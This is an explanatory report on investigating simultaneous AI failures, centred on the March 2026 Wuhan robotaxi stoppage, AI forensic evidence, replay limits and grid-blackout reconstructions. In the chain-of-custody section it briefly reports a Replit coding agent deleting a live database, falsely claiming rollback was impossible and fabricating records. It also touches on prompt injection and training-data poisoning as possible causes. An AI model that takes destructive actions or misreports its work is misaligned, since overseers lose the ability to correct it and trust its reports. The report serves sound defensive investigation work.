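# Telling accident from attack after a large simultaneous AI failure

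## The four explanations for a mass AI failure

When many deployed AI systems fail at once, investigators have to work out whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Engineers call the failure of several units from one shared cause a common-cause failure, or a common-mode failure if the units also fail in the same way. The shared cause may be a natural event such as a power cut, a defect that the developers introduced by mistake, an attack from outside, or sabotage by someone on the staff. AI systems are especially exposed to shared causes because thousands of copies often share the same model, updates and servers. Few mass AI failures have been publicly investigated, so most of the method for telling these causes apart comes from aviation, power grids and computer intrusions.

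### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in traffic across Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and officers went out with Apollo Go staff. The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from one traffic officer, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100, on the city's ring roads and other main routes, and mentions several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries.

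Passengers' accounts differ in ways that matter for the cause. Wang (2026) interviewed Lu Guanggu for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car halted on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After about half an hour, an automated voice gave a "network issue" as the cause. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw a message on the car's screen about an abnormality in the driving system, then pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who attributed the problem to a network fault. A third couldn't get help through the button and needed more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

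Early on 1 April the police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the same day. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said that an inquiry into the root cause had begun and that the authorities would publish its conclusions. A few weeks later the national government stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which kept every operator from enlarging its fleet, starting new tests or entering new cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, citing Bloomberg). Permits were available again by 23 July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

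Apollo Go had also stopped running in other Chinese cities. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, found from the company's app that by late June service had resumed in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou but not in Nanjing or Hefei. Service in Wuhan resumed only at the start of August, in three outlying districts.

Baidu has said very little about the outage. On its results call of 18 May, the chief executive, Robin Li, spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name the outage (MarketBeat, *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Fully driverless rides then fell from 3.2 million in the first quarter to about 1 million in the second. On the August call, Baidu (2026) attributed the drop to "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations" and mentioned a systematic review of its driving systems and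 operations. FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, the company had not disclosed the root cause or the repairs. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), published on 16 November, covered Apollo Go's growth in Shenzhen and Dubai and did not mention Wuhan, though a story about quarterly results would be unlikely to give a root cause.

Press accounts offer a plausible explanation, which is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and each made a minimal-risk stop, as driverless vehicles are programmed to do when they can no longer drive safely. 数智研究社 states this as fact without naming a source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that much the same explanation was likely, because so many cars stopping together pointed to the link with the back-end system more than to the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major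 traffic delays* (2026) left both possibilities open.

The evidence underneath is thin. It comes to an automated message, a remark by a customer-service agent and an expert's inference from the pattern, and the later accounts may only be repeating these. The SOS call that got through complicates the story a little. That car still had a working voice line, so if the cloud link did fail, the break may have been in Baidu's servers and not in the mobile network. (Or the SOS button used a separate connection. No published account settles the point.)

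### What each explanation would have looked like

A natural common cause is a shared condition that nobody intended and that lies outside the system's design, such as a power cut, a severed network link or solar radiation. In Wuhan it could have been a damaged fibre cable between Baidu's servers and the mobile network. Such causes tend to affect other people's equipment too. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and robotaxis run by the American company Waymo stalled and blocked roads. The cause was clear without forensic work. Gioino calls this incident probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. But neither Reuters nor Wang describes a blackout or a wider network outage in Wuhan that night. This counts against a large natural cause, but is little evidence against a small one, like a single broken cable.

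A design flaw is a defect in design, code, training, configuration or an update that someone introduced without intending harm. For example, an engineer might release new settings for the servers that Wuhan's cars report to, leaving the cars unable to connect. Baidu's change records would then show a release shortly before 8:57 pm, and restoring the old settings would probably reconnect the cars. Apollo Go's history makes such a flaw plausible. In July 2024 several of its cars stalled in Wuhan and held up traffic, and the following month, FintecDaily notes, a map fault led the company to suspend service. The service also operated in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but the failure was reported only in Wuhan. A defect in software shared by every car would probably have stopped cars elsewhere, so a fault in something specific to Wuhan, or in an update that reached Wuhan first, is a better explanation.

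An external attack is deliberate interference by someone without authorised access. An attacker might have flooded Baidu's servers with junk traffic until the cars lost their connection, or broken in and sent the cars a command to stop. To a driver stuck behind one of the cars, either attack would have looked the same as a bad configuration. In the server logs, the flood would appear as a surge of requests and the break-in as a login from an unfamiliar place.

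Two details in the Wuhan record are weak evidence of an attack. Apollo Go's terms of service, which the company updated on 18 August, list hacking among the known risks that riders accept, along with network failure, lost communications and power failure, but these are legal terms covering what could happen on any trip. 王 also reports that organised accounts spread false information and malicious complaints about Baidu after the failure, and that the company went to the police, but people with a grudge or a commercial motive can exploit a breakdown they didn't cause.

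Insider sabotage is deliberate harm by a person using access that came with their work. In the Wuhan version, the same engineer would release the same settings as in the design flaw explanation, but knowing what the settings would do. The change records would look identical, including the name on the release. An AI agent that does damage with access its operators gave it presents a similar difficulty.

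### Mechanism, intent and actor

People who ask what caused a mass failure are usually asking what happened mechanically, whether anyone intended it, and, if so, who. Each question needs its own evidence, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

The police phrase "system failure" barely describes a mechanism and rules out none of the four explanations, though many readers will have taken it to mean an accident. The Wuhan entry on the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu describes the event only as a "reported system failure", which is about all that the public evidence supports.

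The lost cloud link, if it happened, would explain much of how the cars stopped, but not whether anyone intended it. A cut cable, a mistaken configuration, a flood of junk traffic or an engineer who wants to hurt the company can each break the link. The cars respond to the missing signal in the same way whatever the cause, so data on how they stopped can't settle whether someone meant them to. To find that out, investigators have to trace the failure back to whatever broke the link, and then to the people who could have broken it.

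A careless engineer and a saboteur differ in intent. Both had permission to act, and the settings they released may be identical. A saboteur and an outside attacker both mean harm, but only the saboteur has legitimate access. Attribution, which means linking an event to a cause and, where someone acted, to that person or organisation, can therefore succeed in part. Investigators may establish beyond reasonable doubt that somebody broke in but never learn who it was. They may also know within an hour whose account released the update that caused the failure, then spend months determining whether its owner meant any harm.

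The categories can also overlap. Suppose an attacker floods the servers, and the cars stop in live lanes because their designers programmed them to stop wherever they lost the link. That is an external attack, but a design flaw caused much of the damage. Or suppose the attacker logs in with a password stolen from an engineer. The logs show an authorised account taking permitted actions, so the outsider looks like an insider until somebody checks where the engineer was at the time. An employee can also leave traces that suggest a foreign break-in. Investigators who pick one of the four labels early, and then collect only the evidence that fits it, can miss much of what happened.

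### Trigger and weakness

Investigators can resolve some of this overlap by separating the trigger, the event that set off the failure, from the weakness that let it spread. In Wuhan, the weakness was visible on the expressways, but the trigger is unknown.

Zhu told Wang that cars in this position should ideally pull over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Pulling over is also closer to what engineers first had in mind. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, the standard example of a "minimal risk condition" was always a stop on the shoulder or otherwise outside an active travel lane, but the concept has since become badly confused. For example, in its coverage of San Francisco, China Daily describes Waymo's minimum risk condition as one that required the cars to stop in place.

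An industry source, quoted second-hand by FintecDaily, said the Wuhan stoppage was probably a safety mechanism working as intended rather than a defect. That is a fair defence for a single car that has lost its link on a quiet street, but a much weaker one for a hundred cars stopping on expressways at once. TechNode's analysts made roughly this point when they suggested that the mechanism had not allowed for the effect of large-scale failures on traffic. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) traces the problem further back, to whole fleets' dependence on central cloud systems, and both diagnoses could be right.

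A regulator can act on a weakness without knowing what triggered a failure. On 16 June drafters in China finished a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving. As 王 describes it, the standard allows remote assistance but bars the driving system from relying on it for the driving itself. When communications falter, the car has to use its own equipment to respond, for instance by slowing down and pulling over. The industry ministry had put out a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan failure, so the standard should not be read as a verdict on that failure. By August Baidu was telling investors that the standard had been released, according to Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026).

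A car that meets such a rule should do better whether the link fails because of a damaged cable, a bad update or a flood of junk traffic. The rule offers much less protection against an intruder or employee who can send the car commands, because the link is still working. Repairing the weakness is therefore worthwhile under every explanation, but investigators still need to look for the trigger.

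The simplest way to classify a failure is by its trigger, with the weakness recorded alongside. The San Francisco failure then counts as a natural common cause, plus a weakness in how the cars handled dark traffic signals. Waymo has since shipped a software update. The Wuhan failure had an unknown trigger and a known weakness.

### What depends on the answer

The explanations call for different actions, some of them hard to reverse. If a faulty update caused the failure, the operator should roll it back and can probably have the fleet running again soon. If a cable was cut, the operator should repair it and add a second route, since a rollback won't help. If an intruder caused the failure, the operator needs to isolate the affected systems and find out how far the intruder got. A quick rollback may overwrite evidence of the intrusion and leave a stolen password working. A saboteur on the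 staff has to lose access at once, and the police may have grounds for an arrest. An attack by a foreign state raises the question of retaliation.

Mistaking an attack for an accident can be harmful, and so can the reverse. If an operator treats an attack as a glitch, it may put its cars back on the road while the attacker is still inside the network. If it treats a glitch as sabotage, it may ruin an engineer who only made a typing error, and a government that makes the same mistake may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

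Apollo Go's reopening in Wuhan shows why the missing finding matters. The service returned first on the quieter roads of the outer districts. If a design flaw stopped the cars in March, this is a sensible way to test the repair. It gives far less assurance if a person triggered the stoppage, because that person could wait until the cars were back downtown.

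## Securing the evidence before service is restored

When a hundred driverless cars are blocking a city's expressways, the operator's first job is to get them moving. The quickest way is usually to restart the cars or the servers, undo the latest update or install a patch, but each can destroy evidence of what went wrong. A restart clears the memory, undoing an update removes the settings in force at the time, and a patch overwrites the software that failed.

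This conflict long predates today's AI systems. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, observed that returning a computer to a known state had become much easier, while archiving evidence from it had not. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its counterparts in four other countries, lists repairing systems before protecting the data as a common mistake. Early repairs can wipe the memory or alert an intruder, who can then hide their tracks or do more damage. CISA advises collecting evidence before making repairs.

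Shutting down an AI agent to stop the harm can destroy evidence. According to *First Hours*, AI Investigations' playbook for incident responders, killing an agent's process erases its working memory, which is often the only record of why it acted as it did.

Routine automation can also destroy evidence, as it nearly did after a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. A Tesla whose driver was using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a young couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, describes how the car uploaded a snapshot of its camera data to Tesla and, moments later, marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the lawyers found the marked copy in a duplicate of the car's computer,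 and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla had proposed switching on the original computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, and an expert witness explained at the trial that powering up starts automatic processes, including software updates, which put the snapshot at risk. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in February 2026 she also refused to overturn the jury's $243 million verdict, and that Tesla was expected to appeal. The case involved one car, but in a mass failure a similar deletion routine could run on every affected unit at about the same time.

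### What disappears first

Investigators decide what to collect first by using an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. Brezinski and Killalea's version for ordinary computers starts with the processor's own small stores of data, moves on to memory and disks, and ends with archives. In August 2026 Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, proposed a nine-layer version for AI systems. Their main example is a language-model assistant, so some layers fit a driverless car only loosely. They also don't connect the layers to the four explanations, but it is usually clear how each could help. From most to least volatile, the layers are:

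1. Accelerator memory is the working memory of the chips that run the model. The next request may overwrite it. Only whoever runs the chips can reach it, and usually only with recording tools that they installed beforehand. A corrupted value might point to failing hardware or solar radiation.
2. The context window is all the text a language model has to work with when it produces an output, including the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and any documents the system has looked up. It usually vanishes with the request unless the operator logs it. It can expose a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, or a mistake in the operator's own instructions.
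3. Network traffic, including an agent's commands to other software, exists only in transit, so the operator or the network company has to be recording at the time. A recording could distinguish a flood of junk traffic from the silence of a cut cable.
4. Host memory is the ordinary memory of the servers. It lasts until a restart, and the operator or its cloud provider can copy it. It may contain an intruder's program that never touched the disk, or settings that differ from those on file.
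5. Logs of requests, responses and routing decisions last until a deletion schedule reaches them, if anyone switched logging on at all. The operator holds some and the model's provider others, and AI Investigations warns that providers may keep theirs for 30 days or less. They can reveal strange requests or a surge just before the failure.
6. The retrieval store is the collection of documents in which an AI system looks things up. The operator usually holds it. It survives a restart but changes whenever someone edits it. A snapshot can reveal a planted entry or an honest mistake. In a driverless fleet the closest equivalent is probably the map data.
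7. Records of an agent's actions, and the notes it keeps between tasks, last as long as the surrounding software retains them. The operator usually has them. They can show whether an agent took the harmful step and what instruction came before it.
8. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are stable and easy to copy, but often only the developer has them. A comparison with a trusted copy can show that someone altered or swapped the model.
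9. Training data, and the records of how the developer built the model, are the most stable layer and often the hardest for outsiders to obtain. They can reveal data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change the model's behaviour, or an innocent error in the data.

The rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if something more durable would be more useful. But a natural cause may leave little trace in any of the nine layers. If a digger cut a cable, the best evidence is in the network company's records and in the ground. The ranking also has no separate place for the release history of ordinary software and settings, which might be the most useful record in a case like Wuhan.

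### Who can reach the evidence

How much evidence an investigator can collect depends on access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. A developer examining its own model has white-box access, which includes the weights and the training records. Grey-box access covers the logs, settings, instructions and agent records but not the inside of the model, and a company that builds a service on somebody else's model typically has this level. Outside regulators often start with black-box access, so they see only inputs and outputs and have to ask for anything else. Access is usually patchier in practice, and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data. In Wuhan, Baidu presumably had something close to white-box access, while the police would have depended heavily on what Baidu gave them.

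The shortest-lived evidence survives only if someone was already recording it. The weights and training records last much longer, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that they are often the most informative about the cause. But the developer usually keeps them, so the people harmed may have the least access to them.

They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

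The firm has grey-box access and compares its instructions, retrieval store and agent records. It finds that the suspect entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These results narrow the possible causes and give the firm medium confidence in its finding. The model's provider has white-box access and links the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the extra training material that adapts a model to a task. The regulator has black-box access, so it studies a stand-in model that imitates the assistant. It can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but not whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs, and its confidence is low.

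These ratings warrant some caution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe the techniques for linking behaviour to training data as often approximate and difficult to reproduce independently, which casts some doubt on the "high confidence" rating. The provider also has an interest in the result, since the poisoning may have been its own fault. Even a correct finding of poisoning wouldn't establish whether an outsider or an employee planted the examples.

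Their whole scheme is a proposal, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it on a body of real cases. Such cases are hard to find. AI Investigations keeps files on three incidents in which AI agents caused harm, and by June 2026 it had found no published formal investigation of any of them.

The most informative evidence may also be more ordinary than the model's weights. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with documents, audit results and version histories, which can be examined without AI-specific methods, and often leaving the model until last. The paper compares its catalogue of evidence with the public file on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Of the 30 AI-related items in the file, 26 were policies, technical descriptions, audits and similar records. The other four recorded what the car had sensed and how it had responded.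 The model itself was not among the 30 items.

Sabotage was not seriously in question in the Uber case, so investigators had less reason to look inside the model. But release records and server logs still seem better to examine first than the model's weights in a failure like Wuhan's, where the leading explanation is a lost connection. Staeves and colleagues also warn that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody introduced a property deliberately.

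### Restoring a fleet in stages

An operator can preserve evidence by setting aside a sample of its fleet and returning the rest to the road. AI Investigations notes that there is no standard for preserving an AI agent's state at the moment of failure. Operators therefore have to adapt older guidance on computer intrusions. Physical safety comes first, so the crew should move a car standing in a live lane even if evidence is lost.

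The operator then isolates a sample of the cars. It should include cars that failed and cars that kept running, with a range of software versions, hardware and locations. If a hundred cars stopped, a sample of a dozen might be enough. The cars that kept running matter because an odd setting in the failed cars means little if the working ones have it too.

Isolating a unit means disconnecting it from the network while leaving its power on. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, and the Tesla case shows the danger of switching on a machine that is already off. Brezinski and Killalea also warn that some malicious programs wipe evidence when they lose the network, so it is prudent to disconnect one unit and see what happens before disconnecting the others.

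Servers are harder to set aside because a whole fleet may depend on a few of them. If they run as virtual machines (simulated computers), staff can pause one, save its complete state and move the service to a new one.

Meanwhile, somebody else should switch off automatic log deletion and automatic updates across the fleet, and ask the cloud and mobile companies to keep their records. Everyone involved should communicate over a separate network, since an intruder may be reading messages on the usual one.

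Staff then copy the isolated units, starting with the evidence that would be lost soonest, and compute a hash of each copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Analysts work on a second copy and leave the first alone. Staff also record how far each unit's clock differs from UTC, the world's reference time, because an error of a few seconds can make a server fault appear to come after the failure it caused.

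Only then should the operator restart, roll back or patch the rest of the fleet, keeping a copy of whatever it replaces. (The EU's AI Act also has a rule against altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation before informing the authorities.)

Advice conflicts on when to revoke passwords and other credentials. AI Investigations recommends revoking a harmful agent's credentials first, because this stops the agent from acting but leaves its memory intact. If that fails, responders should disconnect the agent, then suspend it, and kill it only as a last resort. But CISA lists premature password resets as a mistake, since an intruder probably has other credentials and will switch to them.

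They differ mostly because each assumes a different culprit. If an AI agent is still deleting files, the operator should revoke its access at once. If the cars have already stopped and a human intruder may be watching, a short delay to copy the evidence is probably worthwhile.

### Chain of custody

Copies are of little use if nobody can show where they came from. A chain of custody documents who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Brezinski and Killalea say it should cover who found and collected the evidence, where and when, who examined it, how each holder stored it, and every transfer between holders.

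In the Tesla case, a police investigator took parts of the car to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. But Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla acknowledged the computer had transmitted data during the visit, and withdrew the testimony. A signed log of each action would probably have avoided the dispute. The police did keep the computer for five years, so there was still data to copy.

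Weights and datasets suit this system because staff can hash them once and store them. A retrieval store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so the record has to give the exact time of the snapshot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list custody of such changeable evidence among the field's unsolved problems, along with custody across organisations, such as when an operator passes evidence to a regulator. If a member of staff may have caused the failure, the copies should go to someone who can't log in to the affected systems.

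People's memories are evidence too, and they fade within days. AI Investigations recommends that witnesses write their accounts separately, before they discuss what happened. It advises against asking an AI agent for its account at this stage, and recommends preserving any explanation the agent has already given without treating it as testimony. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, falsely stated that a rollback was impossible, and fabricated records. Investigators therefore need to know whether an agent could write to its own logs.

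### The limits of replay

Once the evidence is safe, investigators can give the system the same input to see whether it fails again, but an AI system may not produce the same output twice. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally picks among them at random. Operators can remove this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this variation from a second kind, which comes from the servers and remains even at temperature zero.

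In 2025, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the server effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they diverged further from there.

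The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an exact replay may require the same load as on the day of the failure.

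The type of chip also matters. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several chips and batch sizes and found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Replays are therefore least reliable where several tokens originally had similar probabilities.

Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact replay is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. But the operator has to be running the slower software before the failure. If the operator installs it afterwards, the replays will match one another but may not match the original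 output.

Agents' behavior also varies for other reasons. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) couldn't make OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, behave identically even after holding constant everything they could control. When asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled task or edit a notes file, depending on what else was in its context. Replies from outside services also changed. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, so investigators can compare those across a fleet with more confidence than anything the model wrote.

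A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is weak evidence of tampering or of anything else, so investigators should repeat it many times and report how often the failure recurs. Random variation is a poor explanation for a mass failure, because it would tend to make different units go wrong at different times. If someone saved the sensor data and messages a car received, its driving software may well replay more faithfully than a chatbot, because the car's computer doesn't process strangers' requests in the same batch.

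Investigators also have to run the replay on the same version of the model that failed. Providers can update or retire a model without notice, and someone with black-box access may not realise. In the financial advice case, the regulator saves transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already changed the model. If the new version behaves well, the regulator may wrongly conclude that the old one was sound and blame its inputs.

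AI Investigations warns that within weeks it may be impossible to find out what was running, so the firm and the regulator should record the exact model name, version and settings on the first day. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" that helps users track changes, though proving which version ran takes stronger measures.

Outside investigators in Wuhan could face the same difficulty. Baidu may have changed the cars' software before service resumed, so testing the cars now may reveal little about the March failure unless the company kept a copy of the old software and settings.

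## Reconstructing the order of events

Once investigators have copied the evidence, they can start putting events in order. A cause has to come before its effects, so a reliable timeline can eliminate some explanations. It also shows how the failure spread, which can help distinguish between causes, since failures spread differently from a broken server than from a bad update. The main difficulty is that the records come from many separate recorders whose clocks don't match.

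### Correcting the clocks

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis stops one afternoon, and investigators have three records. According to the release system, an engineer put new settings on a central server at 14:02:35. The cars' logs put the first stops at 14:03:10, and the server's log puts its failure at 14:03:30. If these times are right, the first cars stopped 20 seconds before the server failed, so its failure can't have stopped them. Perhaps the cars overwhelmed the server by all requesting help at once.

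In fact the server's clock was 40 seconds fast. Investigators would find and correct the error like this:

1. They choose a reference clock, normally UTC, which GPS receivers supply.
2. They look for an event that the server and a trustworthy clock both recorded. Here the mobile network, which keeps GPS time, logged a message to the server at 14:00:00, and the server logged its arrival at 14:00:40. The message took a fraction of a second, so nearly all of the difference is clock error.
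3. They subtract 40 seconds from every time in the server's log.
4. They repeat the comparison with an event after the failure, because clocks drift. If the error has grown to 42 seconds by then, the right correction for the failure lies between 40 and 42.
5. They give each corrected time a margin of error, sort the events, and look for impossible results, such as a reply that comes before its request.

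| Event | Recorded time | Clock error | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer releases new settings | 14:02:35 | none | 14:02:35 |
| Server fails | 14:03:30 | 40 seconds fast | 14:02:50 |
| First cars stop | 14:03:10 | none | 14:03:10 |

With its clock corrected, the server fails 15 seconds after the release and 20 seconds before the cars stop. Its failure had looked like an effect of the cars stopping, and now looks like the cause. This order holds as long as the clock was more than 20 seconds fast, so an uncertainty of a second or two doesn't change it.

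Comparing the server's clock with UTC when the evidence is collected is easier but less reliable, because the clock may have drifted for days by then. A restart also often corrects the clock, after which nobody can measure the old error directly.

A recorded time can be misleading even if the clock was accurate. An overloaded computer may record the time it processed an event, long after the event happened. People fill in logbooks from memory, and an intruder who controls a machine can edit its log. Investigators should keep the original times next to the corrected ones, and prefer events that two organisations recorded independently.

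### The blackout of August 2003

The largest public reconstruction of this kind followed the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The American and Canadian governments set up a joint task force, which published its findings in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The investigators had to put more than 800 events in order, mostly lines and generators disconnecting, and most of them happened within six minutes.

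NERC, the industry's reliability council, did much of this work. Its *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) describes how each team built a sequence for one region, with help from engineers who knew the local equipment. Investigators then used a shared database to reconcile conflicting time stamps on thousands of events. Many recorders had never been set to the national time standard, so investigators started with the events whose times they trusted and used those to date the others.

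The task force had to correct the times of recorded phone calls by 53 minutes at one organisation and by 60 at another. (A clock left on standard time in summer would be exactly an hour slow.) One call made at 15:36 was logged at 14:43. Without the correction, it would have appeared to come before the first important line failure instead of after the second.

Many power plants reported when a generator shut down without saying whether they meant the moment it detected a problem or the moment, perhaps seconds later, when it stopped supplying power. An operator's log at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, had an entry timed 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it afterwards. If the entry was made at 14:14, somebody in the control room knew of the failure almost an hour and a half before the staff reported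 it.

The task force released a short timeline on 12 September, less than a month after the blackout, and deliberately left out causes and blame.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled, and the operators stopped receiving warnings without realising it. The main server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received automatic pages and restarted the main server, but they didn't tell the control room, and the alarms still weren't working.

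At 15:05:41 a high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Two more lines hit trees and disconnected at 15:32:03 and 15:41:35. The last one had first touched a tree at about 14:27 but had reconnected. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines around Akron began to fail. Neighbouring organisations phoned with warnings, which the operators discounted because their own screens looked normal.

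At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected without touching anything. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, reacted to the heavy load and low voltage as it would to a distant short circuit. Relays on other lines then did the same. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

Three major lines failed over 36 minutes, each adding to the strain on the rest, and the wider collapse then took about seven minutes. If someone had sent a command to open hundreds of switches, there would have been no reason for the slow first hour.

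Physical evidence supported the sequence. Electrical recordings from the first line matched the usual pattern of a short circuit through a tree, and investigators found a burnt tree at the location the recordings implied. A tree-trimming crew saw the second line touch a tree. The investigators found no sustained outages caused by trees on these lines in the previous three years, so the burn marks probably dated from that afternoon.

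The alarm failure was harder to explain. The alarms failed about 13 minutes before the first tree contact, and an attacker planning a blackout might well disable them first. The timeline could show this order, but not why the alarms failed.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the search for the cause of the software crash. Engineers from GE Energy, which made the software, went through about a million lines of code with the utility and outside consultants. They eventually reproduced the crash in a laboratory by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

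About eight weeks after the blackout, investigators identified a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act in an unlucky order. Two parts of the program had written to the same data at once, which corrupted the data and trapped the alarm program in an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

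### How the task force looked for an attack

There were good reasons to suspect malice in the 2003 blackout. Blaster, a computer worm, had begun spreading across the internet three days earlier. In January another worm, Slammer, had knocked out monitoring computers at a FirstEnergy nuclear plant, though the plant was idle at the time. On 18 August the newspaper Al-Hayat published a statement, attributed to al-Qaeda, claiming that the group's fighters had hit two power plants.

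The task force gave these possibilities to a Security Working Group, separate from the engineers who were studying the grid. Its cyber team was led by Canada's federal police and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security institute in Pittsburgh. The team reviewed a study that modelled Blaster's spread and compared it with the outage. Another team examined physical access to control and server rooms, including by insiders. A third went through intelligence reports. The group also kept in touch with the engineers so it could check each suspected cause for signs of tampering.

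The investigation found no evidence that a worm or any malicious person had contributed to the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm system didn't run on Windows, so the Blaster worm couldn't have infected it, though The Register notes that GE did not at first rule out some indirect effect. The al-Qaeda statement claiming responsibility gave no method of attack, and investigators found no sign of an explosion or deliberate damage at any plant. An FBI official told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking".

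However, the group relied mostly on interviews, phone transcripts, intelligence and the engineers' own work. It decided it didn't need to analyse records of software changes or logs from firewalls, routers and intrusion detection systems, though a careful intruder might have left traces in those logs. It also surveyed only the organisations closest to the start of the blackout.

The conclusion is still convincing, mainly because the trees and the race condition account for the critical failures. If the engineers had not found the bug, "no evidence of an attack" would have been a much weaker finding. This example doesn't justify skipping the security logs when investigating an AI failure, especially in a case like Wuhan, where nobody has published a mechanical explanation.

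### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the investigation. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout hadn't affected, led a panel that eventually had 49 members.

Like the 2003 task force, the panel reported the sequence of events separately from the explanation. Its factual report came out on 3 October 2025 and left out analysis, root causes and recommendations (Gouverneur, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*). The final report followed on 20 March 2026. The separation was useful because people were already arguing over whether Spain's reliance on renewable energy was to blame (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026), and both sides could at least start from the same sequence.

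Earlier that day the grid had shown unusual swings. According to S&P Global, operators responded by reducing the flow of power between Spain and France, changing how a cross-border link operated and connecting more lines in southern Spain. The voltage returned to between 390 and 420 kilovolts, then began to rise again, still within the permitted range.

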